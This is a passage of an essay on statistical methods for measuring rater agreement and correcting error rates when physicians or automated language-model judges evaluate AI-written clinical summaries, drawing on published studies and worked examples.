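Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, measured agreement between raters as a plain percentage. For each of 100 hospital stays, residents edited two summaries, one written by physicians and one by a system built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two hospital physicians then compared each edited pair on a five-step scale, from one version being significantly better to the other being so. Depending on the quality being rated, they gave the same answer for 26% to 47% of pairs and were within one step of each other for 63% to 88%.

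The 88% is less reassuring when compared with what chance would produce. In the 200 evaluations of freedom from confabulations, reviewers found no difference in 64.5%, slightly favoured the physicians' version in 21.5%, strongly favoured it in 4.5% and favoured the model's in 9.5%. Two people answering at random in those proportions would agree exactly about 47% of the time, and would probably come within one step more than 80% of the time. The reviewers' highest exact agreement on any quality was also 47%, so they can't have agreed exactly about confabulations more often than chance would predict.

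Small and colleagues may still be right that the physicians' versions contained slightly fewer confabulations on average, because two reviewers can both lean towards those versions overall without agreeing on which pairs show the difference. But the ratings are poor evidence about any particular summary. Small and colleagues also cite the reviewers' agreement as grounds for treating all 200 evaluations as independent, although strong agreement would have been a reason not to.

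While the researchers were developing their quality standard, three reviewers judged 24 summaries, with ICCs of 0.83 for completeness, 0.83 for conciseness and 0.76 for cohesiveness. The researchers report that these ICCs are for the average of three fixed raters, so the values for a single reviewer would be about 0.62, 0.62 and 0.51. The researchers did not calculate an ICC for confabulations because they expected too few.

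#### High agreement near the ceiling

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement. Eight clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital rated 292 pairs of discharge summaries, each with one summary by a physician and one by GPT-4o. Two clinicians rated each pair, scoring completeness, correctness and conciseness from 1 to 5. Gwet's AC2 for the total score was 0.866 for the AI summaries and 0.851 for the physicians'.

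AC2 extends AC1 to scales by giving partial credit for near misses. A common choice of weights gives a pair of scores *i* and *j* on a five-point scale a credit of 1 − |*i* − *j*|/4, so a 5 and a 4 count as three-quarters of an agreement. Another choice squares the distance, so that the same pair earns 0.94. The chance term is

*p*ₑ = *T* / (*m*(*m* − 1)) × Σ*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ),

where *m* is the number of points on the scale, *T* is the sum of the weights for all possible pairs of scores, and *p*ᵢ is the share of ratings with score *i*.

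Like AC1, AC2 can be high when scores carry no information. If two clinicians never read the summaries and each gave a 5 at random seven times out of ten and a 4 otherwise, their AC2 would be 0.85 with the first set of weights and 0.96 with the second. The Dutch scores were about as close to the ceiling, with a median total of 14 out of 15 for both kinds of summary and a median of 5 for correctness. This ceiling effect, which Mehri and colleagues acknowledge, makes their AC2 of 0.93 for the correctness of AI summaries hard to interpret. The study's clinicians also had no access to the full record, so they could agree that a summary seemed correct without being able to check.

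The two raters also answered yes or no to whether they would trust each summary in routine care. Readers can calculate the other coefficients from the counts in the paper. The values below assume that each rater said yes in half of the cases where the two disagreed.

| | AI summaries | Physicians' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Both clinicians trusted it | 249 | 279 |
| Only one trusted it | 34 | 13 |
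| Neither trusted it | 9 | 0 |
| Percent agreement | 88% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| AC1 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Agreement on distrust | 35% | 0% |

The column for AI summaries nearly matches the invented example with 100 claims. When one clinician distrusted an AI summary, the other also distrusted it only about a third of the time. AC1 is highest for the physicians' summaries, even though the two clinicians never distrusted the same one.

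#### Low agreement near the ceiling

When most ratings are near the top of the scale, a different coefficient can make agreement look very poor. *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) studied impressions, the short conclusions at the end of radiology reports, for 200 reports on CT scans of cancer patients. Each report had one impression by the original radiologist, one by a specialized model from Rad AI and one by OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4.1. Rad AI funded the study and employed several of the researchers. Three independent radiologists rated the impressions from 1 to 3, and some of their cases overlapped so that the researchers could measure agreement.

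| Quality | Average score for the three kinds of impression | Krippendorff's alpha (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.80, 2.85 and 2.88 | 0.03 (−0.10 to 0.16) |
| Completeness | 2.73, 2.66 and 2.91 | 0.30 (0.09 to 0.50) |
| Conciseness | 2.72, 2.80 and 1.36 | 0.67 (0.54 to 0.76) |

The radiologists agreed well about conciseness because the difference in length was obvious. GPT-4.1's impressions were around twice as long as the others, and the radiologists marked them down for it. Correctness scores barely varied, which lowers alpha, as it does kappa and the ICC. With AC2, agreement on the same correctness scores would probably have looked excellent.

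Phadke and colleagues think the low agreement reflects legitimate differences in clinical judgement and communication preferences. That is plausible for completeness but less convincing for correctness, because an impression that contradicts the scan's findings is wrong whatever a radiologist prefers. An alpha of 0.03 could mean that the radiologists agreed on nearly every impression and differed over a handful of trivial points, or that each caught serious errors the others missed. Only the underlying ratings could show which happened. The study deliberately omitted a training or calibration phase, so some of the disagreement may come from radiologists interpreting the scale differently.

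### What to report

Under the *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021), which is based on guidelines that Kottner and colleagues published in 2011, researchers should specify both the raters and the population they rated. For ratings of AI summaries, they should also give the following:

1. **The raw table.** Publish the counts from the original ratings, before any discussion. For two raters this takes four numbers per error type, and for larger groups it can be the number of claims that none, one, two or more of them flagged. Readers can then calculate whichever coefficient they prefer, and catch mistakes. Mehri and colleagues, for example, print an AC2 of 0.88 with an interval of 0.92 to 0.96, which can't be right.

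2. **The coefficient and its form.** For an ICC, state whether it describes one rater or an average, how many raters the average includes, and whether differences in strictness count as error. If a hospital will rely on one physician per summary, the figure for one rater should come first. For AC2 and weighted kappa, state the weights.

3. **How rare the error was.** Give the share of claims that each rater flagged. Readers need it to judge whether a low kappa or a high AC1 comes mainly from rarity.

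4. **An interval.** For the invented 100 claims, a standard large-sample calculation gives a 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.65 for kappa, which is compatible with anything from no agreement beyond chance to fairly good agreement. The interval for AC1 is 0.85 to 0.97, but that precision comes mostly from the 90 claims that nobody disputed. Claims from the same summary tend to share problems, so it is safer to calculate intervals by repeatedly resampling whole summaries instead of single claims.

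5. **Agreement by error type.** Report fabrications and omissions separately, with the number of flags behind each percentage. If a pilot turns up too few fabrications to measure agreement on them, the evaluator can add summaries that are likely to contain some. Those belong in a separate table, because raters who are right 95% of the time would see their kappa rise from 0.45 to 0.81 simply because fabrications had gone from 5% of the claims to half.

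## Turning disagreeing ratings into an error rate

A hospital can't determine how many errors its summaries contain from agreement statistics alone, however complete. If one physician flags a claim as fabricated and two accept it, the evaluator has to decide whether to count it as an error, and how they decide such cases can change the error rate severalfold.

Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012) measured agreement in chart review in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*. Thirty American and Canadian physicians read the same 319 reports from Ontario about patients who developed new or worse problems after leaving hospital. Each physician rated from 1 to 6 how far medical care had caused the problem, and a score of 4 or more counted as an adverse event. They had standardized training but never compared their answers. The median kappa between pairs of physicians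 was 0.26.

| Rule for counting a case as an adverse event | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one physician says so | 312 | 97.8% |
| A majority say so | 111 | 34.8% |
| All 30 say so | 0 | 0% |

The top and bottom rules can each seem reasonable with two or three raters, as in most studies of AI summaries, but nobody would choose either with 30.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

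In this Ottawa study, the share of cases that each physician called adverse events ranged from 7% to 68%, so their votes can't all have been equally informative. To weigh the votes, an evaluator needs each rater's sensitivity (the share of real errors the rater flags) and specificity (the share of correct items the rater doesn't flag). Measuring these normally requires knowing which items contain errors, but latent class analysis estimates them from the pattern of agreement among raters.

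The method assumes that every case belongs to one of two hidden classes, here adverse events and everything else, and that the raters judge independently within each class. Suppose a share *P* of cases are real events, and all raters have the same sensitivity *Se* and specificity *Sp*. The probability that a particular *k* of *n* raters flag a case, and the others don't, is

*P* × *Se*ᵏ(1 − *Se*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + (1 − *P*) × (1 − *Sp*)ᵏ*Sp*ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

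The first term covers real events and the second covers false alarms. The software starts with rough estimates of *P*, *Se* and *Sp* and calculates how likely each case is to be real. It then uses those probabilities to improve the estimates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

Forster and colleagues estimated that 46.4% of the cases were adverse events (their abstract gives 47.6%). The average physician had a sensitivity of 0.64 and a specificity of 0.83, but individual sensitivities ranged from 0.06 to 0.93 and specificities from 0.50 to 0.98.

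Dividing the first term of the formula by the whole sum gives the probability that a particular case is an adverse event. That probability was 62% for a case with 12 flags out of 30 and 99% for one with 14. A minority of flags could be enough because the physicians missed real events (36%) more often than they raised false alarms (17%). This is why the estimated rate is higher than the 34.8% from majority vote. With only three reviewers, all three had to flag a case for the probability to exceed 95%.

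That three-out-of-three rule doesn't work for rare errors. Each flag multiplies the odds that an error is real by 0.64/0.17, or about 3.8. If only 2% of claims are fabrications, the odds start at 2 to 98, and three flags out of three raise the probability to just 52%. Raising it above 95% would take six out of six.

### When raters share a blind spot

Independence means that, once we know whether a claim is a real error, knowing one rater's answer doesn't help us predict another's. This is unlikely to hold for raters who read the same record and have similar training. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* makes the same point about medical tests, which often work in similar ways and may all miss mild cases. Ignoring the dependence can bias the estimated rate as well as the estimated accuracies.

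The Ottawa ratings cast doubt on independence. If the 30 physicians had raised false alarms independently at the estimated rates, we would expect fewer than one of the 319 cases to receive no flags, but seven received none. Some cases were probably much clearer than others, which would fit Forster and colleagues' suggestion that care contributes to bad outcomes by degrees.

If raters share a blind spot, the analysis can miss errors completely. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are fabrications, but for 25 of them the contradicting evidence is in a scanned document that no rater opens. The raters each catch 80% of the other 25. Latent class analysis will class the hidden 25 as correct and estimate an error rate of 2.5% and a sensitivity of 80%, when the true figures are 5% and 40%, yet the model will appear to fit perfectly. A shared mistake can instead make correct claims look like errors, as could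 have happened with correct day counts when the surgeons marked down AI summaries because of wrong dates in the physicians' notes.

Three raters are too few to test whether their errors are independent. Their answers to a yes-or-no question can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. A model with one error rate and a separate sensitivity and specificity for each rater has seven unknowns, so estimating it leaves no numbers for the test. Two raters give three numbers for five unknowns, which is too few even to estimate the model without further assumptions.

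In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated five medical tests with a sensitivity of 0.65, close to that of the Ottawa physicians. When four of the tests tended to make the same mistakes, a model that assumed their errors were independent gave biased estimates of their accuracy. Treating one imperfect test as the truth also caused substantial bias, and evaluators do much the same when they use a single senior physician's labels as the answer key. Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers aren't sure it exists, because doing so reduces precision only slightly.

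The estimates get worse when errors are rare. In simulations of tests for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, *Latent Class Analysis* found that estimates of prevalence and sensitivity could be very unreliable when few people had the disease and researchers didn't know anyone's true status. A large sample didn't always solve this.

The hidden classes may also not match the categories the researchers had in mind. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to all 480 deaths over three months at The Ottawa Hospital, with four physicians reviewing each one. The method put 8.4% of the deaths in a class the researchers labelled "possibly preventable". But reviewers gave deaths in that class the lowest preventability rating half the time, and the reviewers' estimated sensitivity was only 25%. Kobewka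 and colleagues concluded that only a fraction of these deaths would have been preventable. With AI summaries, the software might separate claims that sound odd from claims that sound normal, so an evaluator should read some of the claims in each class before calling either class "fabrications".

### Why rare errors are easy to overstate

To see how voting rules affect rare errors, suppose three independent raters with the Ottawa accuracies check 1,000 claims, 20 of which are fabrications.

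| Rule | Claims counted as fabrications | Real fabrications among them | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater alone | 179 | 13 | 18% |
| Any of three raters | 439 | 19 | 44% |
| At least two of three | 89 | 14 | 9% |
| All three | 10 | 5 | 1% |

The true rate is 2%. Only the unanimity rule produces an estimate close to that, within a factor of two, but it misses 15 of the 20 fabrications. A single rater catches 13 of the fabrications but also wrongly flags 167 of the 980 correct claims (17%).

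These accuracies come from judging whether care caused an injury, which is harder than comparing a claim with a record. A good summary rater should raise far fewer false alarms. With a specificity of 0.99 and the same sensitivity, one rater would report 2.3% and a majority of three 1.4%, so the majority rule can turn an overestimate into an underestimate.

When events are rare, even fairly accurate reviewers' flags are often wrong. *Combining ratings from multiple physician reviewers helped to overcome the uncertainty* (2007) estimated a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.94 for three physicians. In its simulations, with adverse events in 3% of cases, a single reviewer's flag was right only 31% of the time. When two of three reviewers flagged a case, that rose to 51%.

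Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) argue in *Overestimating Outcome Rates* that random rating errors tend to inflate the measured rate of an outcome when fewer than about 20% of cases have it, because raters can wrongly include many more cases than they can wrongly leave out. They estimate that a majority vote of three reviewers can overstate the rate of preventable deaths by 50% to 100%, compared with a reliable measure such as the ratings of 50 reviewers per case. Their example assumes a reliability of about 0.45 for the average of three reviewers, or roughly 0.21 for one.

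However, raters who very rarely raise false alarms can understate the error rate. When the true fabrication rate is 2% and a rater's sensitivity is 0.64, false alarms and missed errors cancel out at a specificity of about 99.3%. A single rater reports too many errors if specificity is lower than that, and too few if it is higher. An evaluator who hasn't measured specificity can't tell whether the published rate is too high or too low.

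Real chart reviews show how much the rule for combining ratings matters. *Incidence and types of adverse events and negligent care*, a study of hospitals in Utah and Colorado, found adverse events in 2.9% of hospitalizations. *The Reliability of Medical Record Review for Estimating Adverse Event Rates* (Thomas, Lipsitz and Studdert, 2002) then examined three independent reviews of 500 records from the two states. Kappa between the sets of reviews was about 0.4, and the adverse event rate varied substantially with how many reviewers had to agree and how confident they had to be.

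This had consequences for the US Institute of Medicine's famous estimate that medical errors kill 44,000 to 98,000 Americans a year. According to California Healthline's *New Study Questions Results of 1999 Institute of Medicine Report*, the study concluded that the number of deaths could be anywhere from 50% lower to 30% higher, depending on the rules. The highest estimate is 2.6 times the lowest.

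### Correcting the rate

If an evaluator knows the raters' sensitivity and specificity, there is a direct way to remove the expected bias. The share of claims that a rater flags, *p*, consists of real errors caught and correct claims wrongly flagged:

*p* = *Se* × *P* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *P*).

Solving for the true rate gives

*P* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the researchers who published it in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for AI models that rate text, and the algebra is identical for physicians. For the single rater in the table,

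*P* = (0.1794 + 0.83 − 1) / (0.64 + 0.83 − 1) = 0.0094 / 0.47 = 0.02.

The formula recovers the 2% exactly because the example supplies the exact accuracies. In practice, the result is unstable because, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains, a small denominator can make the uncertainty very large. Here the denominator of 0.47 roughly doubles any random error in the flagged share. Even with the accuracies known exactly, a sample of 1,000 independent claims would give a 95% interval for the error rate from about −3% to 7%.

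Uncertainty about specificity makes the corrected rate even less reliable when errors are rare. The 95% interval for the Ottawa physicians' common specificity is 0.813 to 0.839, which gives corrected rates from −1.7% to 3.8%. The interval for sensitivity, 0.626 to 0.660, gives rates only between 1.9% and 2.1%. An evaluator with limited money should therefore spend most of it on measuring false alarms. A negative result means the sample is too small or the assumed accuracies are wrong, and changing it to zero would hide the problem.

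The accuracies usually have to be estimated from a separate set of claims whose true status is known. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to use these estimates in the formula and calculate a confidence interval, and proposes a way to choose the known claims that narrows the interval. The known claims should resemble the ones being evaluated. For example, a specificity measured on short clinic notes may be too high for intensive care records, where support for a correct claim is harder to find.

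The correction doesn't help when raters flag nothing, because with *p* = 0 the formula gives zero or a negative number whatever the true rate is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) discusses an automated check on AI agents that reported a rate of 0%, although it caught only about a fifth of known failure patterns. An evaluator who knows the sensitivity can still calculate an upper limit on the true rate. If a rater flags none of 1,000 independent claims, the 95% upper limit is about 0.5% with a sensitivity of 0.64 and about 1.5% with a sensitivity of 0.2.

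### Planting errors to measure accuracy

Evaluators of AI summaries can create errors on purpose, which researchers who study injured patients can't do. Forster and colleagues suggest calibrating reviewers on a training set before choosing which reviewers to use. Summaries with planted errors could serve as that training set and also provide the known cases needed for the correction.

1. Choose summaries similar to those in the main evaluation, and have two people trace every claim to a passage in the source record. Correct or remove any claim they can't trace.
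2. Plant some errors in them, such as a changed dose, a drug marked as given when the doctor only considered it, or a deleted fact from the agreed list of essentials. Record where each one is.
3. Mix these summaries with the ordinary ones, without telling the raters which are which. Keep the altered summaries out of patients' records.
4. Calculate sensitivity from the planted errors and specificity from the verified claims that nobody changed.

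Suppose a rater catches 45 of 60 planted fabrications and wrongly flags 40 of 2,000 verified claims. The estimated sensitivity is 0.75 and the specificity 0.98. If the rater flags 3.5% of the claims in the ordinary summaries, the corrected rate is

(0.035 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.98 − 1) = 2.1%.

Uncertainty in the share of false alarms (95% interval: 1.5% to 2.7%) would by itself allow corrected rates from 1.1% to 2.7%, so two thousand verified claims are barely enough.

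Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. A planted error has to be indisputably wrong, so people tend to invent obvious ones, such as ten times the usual dose. A language model's own errors are usually plausible for the patient, like the pack-years that the AI note calculated from "about fifteen years" of smoking. A planted sentence may clash with the text around it, and raters who find several errors in quick succession may start reading more carefully.

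If the same rater catches only half of natural fabrications, the true rate in the example is 3.1%, so the correction would understate it by a third. The best source of realistic errors is probably earlier summaries by the same kind of AI system. The evaluator can put these errors into similar cases, keep their number low and include some that earlier raters missed. Even then, it is sensible to treat the measured sensitivity as an upper limit.

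Planted omissions are harder to make realistic. Deleting a drug from a list can leave an odd gap, and raters may still disagree about whether the drug belonged there. Planted omissions should be limited to facts that everyone on a panel considered essential, so a rater's sensitivity to more debatable omissions will remain unknown.

### A percentage of what?

An error rate also depends on its denominator. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in their AI notes. A doctor who reads whole notes will want to know how many notes contain at least one. If errors occur independently at a rate *r* per sentence, the share of notes with *m* sentences that contain one is

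1 − (1 − *r*)ᵐ.

If errors occur independently in 1.47% of sentences, a note with 30 sentences, about the average in the study, has a 1 − 0.9853³⁰ = 36% chance of containing at least one. The chance is 14% for 10 sentences and 77% for 100. For the same notes, a vendor could therefore advertise an error rate of 1.47% per sentence and a critic could cite 36% per note.

The estimate that 36% of notes contain a hallucination is probably too high for the study as a whole, because the errors clustered. One of the 18 configurations, which first broke the transcript into separate facts, produced 54 hallucinations in its 25 notes, while an earlier one with a structured prompt produced 9. If we separate the configuration with 54 from the rest and assume that errors are independent within each group, the estimate falls to about 31%. Further clustering within notes would lower it more. Counting the affected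 notes directly is better than estimating their number from the sentence rate.

The same study shows how different denominators can mislead a comparison between types of error. Its omission rate was 3.45%, a little over twice the hallucination rate. But the omission rate is a share of the sentences in the transcripts (1,712 of 49,590), because an omission has no sentence in the note, while the hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the notes. Per note, there were 3.8 omissions and 0.42 hallucinations, a ratio of nine to one. Asgari and colleagues point out that hallucinations were more likely to be major (44% against 16.7%), but there were still 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations.

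*Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries*, the 2024 preprint of Williams and colleagues' study, reports hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries. This older result looks similar to the 36% but measures something else. Both studies used June 2023 versions of GPT-4, so their figures are weak evidence about current models. The emergency summaries had a median length of only 235 words. If that is about 15 sentences, 42% of summaries corresponds to roughly 3.6% of sentences, more than twice the rate in the consultation notes.

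Some of that difference comes from the test itself. The most common hallucination in the emergency summaries was GPT-4 filling in text that the researchers had removed to protect patients' identities. This would not happen at a hospital whose records have no redactions. Other hallucinations were follow-up instructions or warnings about when to return, which were often appropriate but absent from the doctor's note. When Williams and colleagues excluded these types of error, the share of summaries with no errors of any kind rose from 33% to 47%.

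The correction formula also requires the sensitivity and the error rate to be measured in the same unit. *Catching One in Five* warns against using a sensitivity measured for whole patterns of failure to correct a rate per turn of conversation. With summaries, a rater might notice something wrong in 90% of the summaries that contain errors but catch only 60% of the individual errors. The 90% applies when correcting a rate per summary, and the 60% applies when correcting a rate per claim.

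### Comparing AI summaries with physicians' summaries

Many hospitals mainly want to know whether an AI makes more errors than their physicians do. Rating mistakes don't cancel out when the same people rate both. Edwards (2026) notes in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that misclassification often biases comparisons as well as rates. If one product fabricates 2% of its claims and another 1%, a single rater with the Ottawa accuracies would report about 17.9% and 17.5%. The first product makes twice as many errors, but its reported rate is only 3% higher.

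*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) describes one of the more careful comparisons. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco chose 100 hospital stays of three to six days and had GPT-4 Turbo, a now outdated model, write a discharge summary for each. Twenty-two senior physicians rated these and the original physicians' summaries without knowing who had written which. Two hospital physicians independently checked each summary for errors against the patient's notes.

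| Errors per summary | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Total | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The AI summaries had 60% more errors than the physicians' summaries, mostly because they left more out. The physicians' summaries had slightly more hallucinations, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Some of those hallucinations may have been facts the physicians knew but nobody had written in the notes.

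The researchers merged duplicates, so an error counted once whether one or both reviewers reported it. This is the "any flag" rule with two raters. It catches more real errors than one reviewer would, but it also keeps every false alarm from either of them. Blinding makes reviewers less likely to be harsher on the AI, but it doesn't prevent false alarms.

If false alarms were equally common in both sets of summaries, they would reduce the relative difference between the two totals. The study doesn't establish how common they were, so the numbers in the first column below are assumptions.

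| False alarms per summary | Real errors flagged, AI | Real errors flagged, physicians | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.91 | 1.82 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.41 | 1.32 | 1.8 |
| 1.0 | 1.91 | 0.82 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 0.32 | 4.4 |

The difference stays at 1.09 errors per summary in every row. Missed errors have the opposite effect. If reviewers overlooked half the real errors in both sets, the true difference would be twice the measured one, but the ratio would be the same. A hospital should therefore look at both the difference and the ratio, and plant errors in both kinds of summary if it wants to correct them.

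The assumption of equal false alarms is only a convenient one. The AI summaries were more concise, so reviewers had fewer statements to flag wrongly, but those who prefer thorough summaries may have reported more omissions. If the extra omission reports gave the AI summaries more false alarms overall, the 60% could be an overestimate.

The harm scores also depend on the denominator. On a scale from 0 to 7, reviewers scored the average error for harm at 1.35 in the AI summaries and 1.34 in the physicians'. These similar averages don't show that the summaries were equally safe, because they leave out how many errors each summary had. When reviewers scored whole summaries, the AI's averaged 0.84 and the physicians' 0.36. Ratings of overall quality hardly differed, at 3.67 and 3.77 out of 5.

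Only 6 errors in the AI summaries and 5 in the physicians' summaries scored 4 or more, the level for potential permanent harm. With so few, one or two false alarms could change which group has more. A new pair of physicians could quickly check those 11 passages against the notes, and the results would probably be better evidence about safety than any statistical correction of the totals.

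## Testing an automated judge against experts who disagree

An automated judge is a language model that rates text in place of a human. It costs far less than a physician, so many evaluators would like to use one. To check whether a judge is good enough, they usually compare its labels with physicians' labels and count every difference as the judge's mistake.

This method also penalizes the judge when the physicians are wrong. In the cardiac surgery study, a judge that looked up the correct postoperative days would probably have disagreed with the surgeons and scored badly, while one that relied on the physicians' faulty notes would have scored well. If 8% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 92%, and a judge that repeats the physicians' mistakes can score higher.

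### How VeriFact's judge compared with clinicians

Chung and colleagues built VeriFact's judge on Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model that newer ones have long surpassed. Their software splits a patient's notes into facts and stores them in a searchable database. For each claim in a summary, it retrieves the facts that seem most relevant, and Llama labels the claim using those facts. Retrieving more facts improved the results more than changing any other setting, up to 50 facts, the most the team's hardware allowed.

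The paper's abstract compares the judge's agreement with the final labels (92.7%) to the clinicians' highest agreement with one another (88.5%), and suggests that VeriFact is better at fact-checking than the average clinician. But the 92.7% is for sentences and the 88.5% is for claims. The table shows sentences and claims separately, and covers only AI-written summaries.

| Unit | Judge and final labels | Pairs of clinicians | One clinician and the majority (estimate) |
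|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 88.8% | 88.5% | 94.3% |
| Sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% | 92.4% |

The final labels came mostly from majority votes, which are easier to match than an individual's labels because voting removes some individual mistakes. For a fair comparison, we need to know how often a single clinician matched the majority. If every disagreement among the three clinicians was two to one, the formula for their average pairwise agreement reduces to *A* = *u* + (1 − *u*)/3, where *u* is again the share of unanimous claims.

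Clinicians match the majority on all the unanimous claims and, on average, on two-thirds of the others. The last column shows their average agreement with the majority, *u* + 2(1 − *u*)/3, which simplifies to (1 + *A*)/2. Three-way splits would lower these estimates by about 0.6 percentage points if they were as common here as in the whole dataset.

In this comparison, the judge did worse than a typical clinician on claims and about as well as one on sentences. But the comparison favours the clinicians, because each clinician's own vote counted towards the majority.

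A fairer test leaves that vote out. The evaluator sets one clinician aside, compares both that clinician and the judge with the other two, and repeats this for each clinician. The clinician or judge being scored earns a full point for matching both of the others and half a point for matching one. The clinicians' average score equals their pairwise agreement, which is 88.5% for claims and 84.7% for sentences.

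The judge's score on this test is lowest if it made all its mistakes on claims where the clinicians were unanimous, and highest if it made them all on claims where the clinicians split. With only two-to-one splits, the possible range is 83% to 91% for claims and 85% to 90% for sentences. On sentences, the judge therefore agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another, or better, but on claims it could have done better or worse than a clinician.

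Both of the judge's figures are also the best results from several configurations that the researchers compared using the same labels, so they are probably a little too high. They are a poor measure of how well the judge detects fabrications. If 90% of the final labels were "supported", a program that gave every claim that label would score 90%. One of the judge's best configurations labelled no AI-written sentence "not addressed".

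The judge did worse on physicians' text, which contains more information from outside the notes. Even when the researchers merged the two negative labels, it matched only 79.2% of the final labels for claims. Chung and colleagues warn that the judge's accuracy may fall towards that level when a doctor edits an AI draft and adds information from outside the notes.

### Automated scores on the PDSQI-9

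A judge can also fill in a rating form. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* tested this with the summaries and physicians' scores from the validation of the PDSQI-9, keeping 40 of the 200 summaries for the final test. The judges received the patient's notes, the summary, the scoring rules and the specialty of the doctor who would read the summary. The best judge was OpenAI's o3-mini, now outdated, with five examples in its prompt. It took 22 seconds and cost about five cents per summary, while a physician took about ten minutes.

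The ICC between o3-mini and the physicians was 0.818. The researchers calculated it from the median score of seven physicians and the median of seven o3-mini runs, so it doesn't measure o3-mini's agreement with a single physician. They used ICC(3,k), which here gives the reliability of the average of the two medians. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the agreement between the medians is about 0.69, close to the Krippendorff's alpha of 0.677 that the study also reports.

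The ICC also seems to pool the scores for all the qualities on the form. Its 95% interval, 0.772 to 0.854, is almost exactly what the standard formula gives for 320 pairs of scores, which is 40 summaries times the eight items with a five-point scale. If the scores are pooled, part of the agreement may come from some items generally getting higher scores than others. A judge could then reach a respectable ICC without being able to tell an accurate summary from an inaccurate one.

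The ICC also doesn't reflect o3-mini's leniency. The model's scores usually equalled the physicians' or were one point higher. On the accuracy item, one point can be the difference between a major fabrication and a detail in the wrong context.

The researchers also tried replacing each physician in turn with o3-mini and adding it as an eighth rater. Neither change significantly affected the ICC, but one rater has little influence on an average of seven. If seven physicians' scores correlate with one another at 0.48, the ICC for their average is 0.87. Replacing one physician with someone who scores at random lowers it only to 0.79, and a mediocre judge would lower it much less.

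Having several copies of o3-mini discuss each summary lowered the ICC to 0.768, but their scores no longer tended to be lenient. In one example, o3-mini alone gave a summary 3 for organization because one statement had the wrong timing. The physicians' median was also 3, but the copies settled on 5 after a discussion.

### When a near miss counts as agreement

A judge's measured agreement with experts also depends on how large a gap between two scores still counts as agreement. In *MedCaseAgent*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system that writes case reports on rare diseases. To test their automated judge, they had five clinical experts review reports on ten hospital cases, which gave 30 pairs of ratings. Two scores on a ten-point scale counted as agreeing if they were no more than two points apart.

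| Quality | Pairs that agreed | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 26 of 30 | 0.69 |
| Clinical coherence | 24 of 30 | 0.76 |
| Citation accuracy | 24 of 30 | 0.73 |
| Factuality | 23 of 30 | 0.74 |
| Hallucination (pass or fail) | 30 of 30 | Undefined |

Two raters who chose at random among 6, 7, 8 and 9 would agree 87.5% of the time under the two-point rule, slightly more often than the judge and the experts did on omissions. The weighted kappas suggest that the actual agreement was well above chance, so they are better evidence than the counts. Of the four scored qualities, omission had the most agreement under the two-point rule but the lowest kappa.

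The perfect agreement on hallucinations is the least informative result because the judge and the experts passed every report. It provides no evidence that the judge can detect a hallucination.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the idea of leaving out one rater into a formal test:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels them too.
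2. The evaluator leaves out one person. For each item, the evaluator calculates the share of the remaining people whose label the judge matched, and the share whose label the left-out person matched.
3. The evaluator counts the items on which the judge did at least as well as the person, and those on which the person did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. A *t*-test checks whether the judge's share of such items is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin. The margin allows for the higher cost of human labels, and is 0.2 if the people are experts.
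5. The evaluator repeats this for each person and corrects for having run several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that, on 100 claims, the left-out physician does better than the judge on 12, the judge does better on 8, and they tie on 80. The physician did at least as well on 92% of the claims and the judge on 88%, a difference of 0.04. The standard error is about 0.045, so

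*t* = (0.04 − 0.20) / 0.045 = −3.6.

The judge wins clearly, even though the physician did better more often. The judge would not win with the margin of 0.1 that Calderon and colleagues use for crowd workers, because *t* would be −1.3.

They tried the test on ten datasets with six models, all now old. On SummEval, a dataset of expert ratings of news summaries, no model passed with instructions alone, but two passed when the prompt included four examples. When they tested each quality separately, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for fluency and consistency. Consistency, which means factual agreement with the source, is the closest of the four to faithfulness.

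#### Passing without finding any errors

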